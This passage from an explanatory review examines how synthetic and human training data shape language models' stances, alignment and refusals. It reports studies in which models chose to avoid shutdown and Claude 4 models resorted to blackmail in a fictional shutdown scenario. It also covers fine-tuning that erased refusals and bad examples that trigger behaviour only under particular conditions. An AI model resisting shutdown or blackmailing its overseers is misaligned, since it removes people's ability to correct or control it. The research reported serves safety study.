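Those figures are for neutral answers about immigration when Bhatia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat models became more neutral on most topics, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5's tendency to answer neutrally or refuse.

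They then applied three preference-training methods: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and a KL penalty; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model. The table shows the largest change in any one stance after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
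| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal or no drift. That is fair for abortion, but the 0.27 shift on climate change is not negligible compared with the 0.38 shift from supervised fine-tuning.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets usually take the same stance, so a model can learn little about opinions from them. To check, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supporting reply as preferred. On immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO did not change it, and when they reversed the preferences, PPO lowered support by only 0.02. They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more drift.

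Supervised fine-tuning therefore sets most stances, and later training seldom moves them far unless the preference data contain conflicting stances on the topic. A model's opinions could then have little to do with the overall share of its training text that people wrote. If people wrote all 550 billion tokens of a pretraining corpus and a model wrote all 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, the human share would be 99.3%, yet the stances would come largely from the model. The experiment leaves part of this open, because Bhatia and colleagues did not fine-tune on human-written answers for comparison, stopped after one generation, and did not account for any values the base models had acquired in pretraining.

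### What pretraining text leaves behind

Pretraining text can have lasting effects on a model's behavior, and the best-studied case is text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news reports and stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

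The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other set, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
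| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

People wrote much of the existing discussion of AI, from science fiction to technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers, and training on it seems to have led models to make worse choices. The text that helped most was synthetic, and the best model was trained on a slightly smaller share of human-written text than the model trained on ordinary text.

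All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. However, the model given documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so models do not simply copy the behavior described in their pretraining text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

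OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and added 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents between pretraining and reasoning training. One version was trained on documents about good AI, one on documents about bad AI, and one on neither. On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions differed in the expected order, though by smaller margins. On most tests in ordinary conversation, the versions trained on documents about good and bad AI scored about the same. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three versions were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the experiment did not test whether such documents make safety training work better.

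In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to shut them down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of chat, and that in settings it did not cover, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only mathematics, coding and reasoning.

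The timing of the text may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of pretraining documents, judging each document by a written constitution. The comments made up about half a percent of the tokens. Two models with three billion weights were trained on them, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the first model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the second. For models about half that size, trained on a fifth of the pretraining text, the gap was about 4 points. Tice and colleagues had found late documents nearly as effective as early ones, but their test scenarios closely resembled the documents.

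The benefit on these dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples expressed the same persona as the comments. Pretraining seems to teach the model a character, but fine-tuning is needed for the assistant to adopt it.

Refusals were more fragile than the other values. After Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Reading the comments from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning data, 5% as many as the chemistry examples, brought the rate back to about 2%. A model had written the replies in those safety examples. This small, fixed set of synthetic text preserved refusals because it showed the desired conduct, whereas the entirely human-written answers in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment did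 not show it and destroyed many refusals.

Safety material in pretraining can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests against standard models but barely changed it for models whose pretraining included safety material. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that further fine-tuning quickly erased safety behaviour learned only in post-training, while behaviour also learned in pretraining lasted better.

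Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about good AI did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on risky advice. O'Brien, one of the researchers on that project, thinks that models take on the conduct described in their training data but is unsure whether this is the most pressing risk. None of these teams trained a successor on their model's outputs, so it is unknown how many generations a disposition learned early in training would survive.

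### Correction from outside the loop

In these experiments, the most useful text was synthetic and followed a standard the developers had set. This fits the argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) that a recursive loop stays sound if it remains "answerable" to something other than its own model, whatever share of the data people wrote. Chess programs can improve by training entirely on their own games, because the rules decide who won. A model can write both conjectures and proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps however confident the model is. If one family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges the results, a rising score may mean only that the models' outputs match their own judgments more closely.

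They also show, with the same mixture formula, that the distance can shrink towards zero even if the human share does not stay above any fixed level. This happens exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original distance remains after nine generations, and it keeps shrinking. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never drops below half its original value.

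The result covers a loop with no steady push. Suppose selection also moves a trait by two points in every generation, as in the earlier example. If the share of human text is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the trait is 20 points from the human rate after twenty generations and still moving away, at half the speed it would have with no human text. A fixed share of 10% would have stopped it at 18 points. A dwindling share of human text can erase an old error, but something else has to correct a steady push.

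In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million synthetic arithmetic examples did worse than the model that had generated them, but accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier chose the examples. Few verifiers are perfect, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a biased one. In its mathematical analysis, the verifier accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to what the verifier expects. Training on the accepted examples can improve the model at first, because filtering removes noise. Over many rounds, however, the model converges on the verifier's beliefs, including its mistakes. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not what it converges to.

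An outside check helps preserve a model's values only if it tests those values. In Absolute Zero, a program independently checked the code but never tested refusals, and the models became less safe. Honesty and kindness have no equivalent of a proof checker, so the judge is usually a person or another model.

A filter that shares the model's faults corrects little. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on examples of an AI resisting temptation, the misconduct rate fell from 22% to 15% if a language model with explicit instructions had filtered the examples. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. They suspect that this model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in such situations. A different dataset, in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate to about 1%, but the rate was 19% if Claude had not rewritten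 each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

This is good evidence for the argument about outside correction, since a model wrote the text throughout and the written standard made most of the difference. It also shows a weakness in the argument, because Claude interpreted the constitution as well as following it, and fixed wording would not prevent drift if a model's reading of it shifted over several generations. Zenil and colleagues see a similar difficulty in open-ended improvement, where the evaluator has to change.

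### When clean data make bad data worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding good data can strengthen the effect of bad data, although people who favour a large human share of the training data often expect it to dilute that effect. In several experiments, a small set of bad examples had little effect when a model trained on them alone. When the researchers added many similar but harmless examples, the model learned the unwanted behaviour and showed it only under particular conditions. Their explanation is that the contrast teaches the model what distinguishes the bad examples, so it ties the behaviour to that feature.

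The effect needs clean data similar to the bad data, and adding unrelated material weakened it. The result shows that a developer cannot judge a batch of data safe by training a model on that batch alone, and that lowering the proportion of bad examples does not always reduce the effect. It does not show that ordinary human text would strengthen a harmful trait, because the clean examples were mostly model-written too.

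### What four anchors hold fixed

Human text is one of several anchors that developers can use, and each keeps something different in place.

| Anchor | What it holds fixed | What can still drift |
|---|---|---|
| A steady human share | Roughly, the range of things people write | Refusals and character from later training; anything under a steady push |
| Restarting from a fixed base model | The starting weights and their leanings | Whatever each generation's data teach |
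| A KL penalty | Average closeness to a reference model | Rare behaviours, and everything if the reference itself moves |
| Human judgements of behaviour | Conduct that people approve of, in the situations they test | Conduct elsewhere, and the judges' own standards |

The choice of starting model for a restart, or of reference model for a KL penalty, determines which values survive. Restarting from a base model can weaken trained refusals, and so can a penalty that keeps a model close to an unaligned base. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that models more resistant to attack had moved further from the original model in their replies to malicious requests. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO's penalty preserved stances because the reference was the fine-tuned model, which already had them.

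Human judgement is the only one of the four that applies directly to conduct, but it is slow and expensive, and people cannot judge every reply. The safety examples that Minder and colleagues mixed back in suggest a cheaper way to supplement it. Developers can decide once what a good reply looks like, check a few thousand examples against that standard, and include them in the training data for every generation. Any mistake in the examples would also be repeated in every generation, so people would still have to test what the models do.
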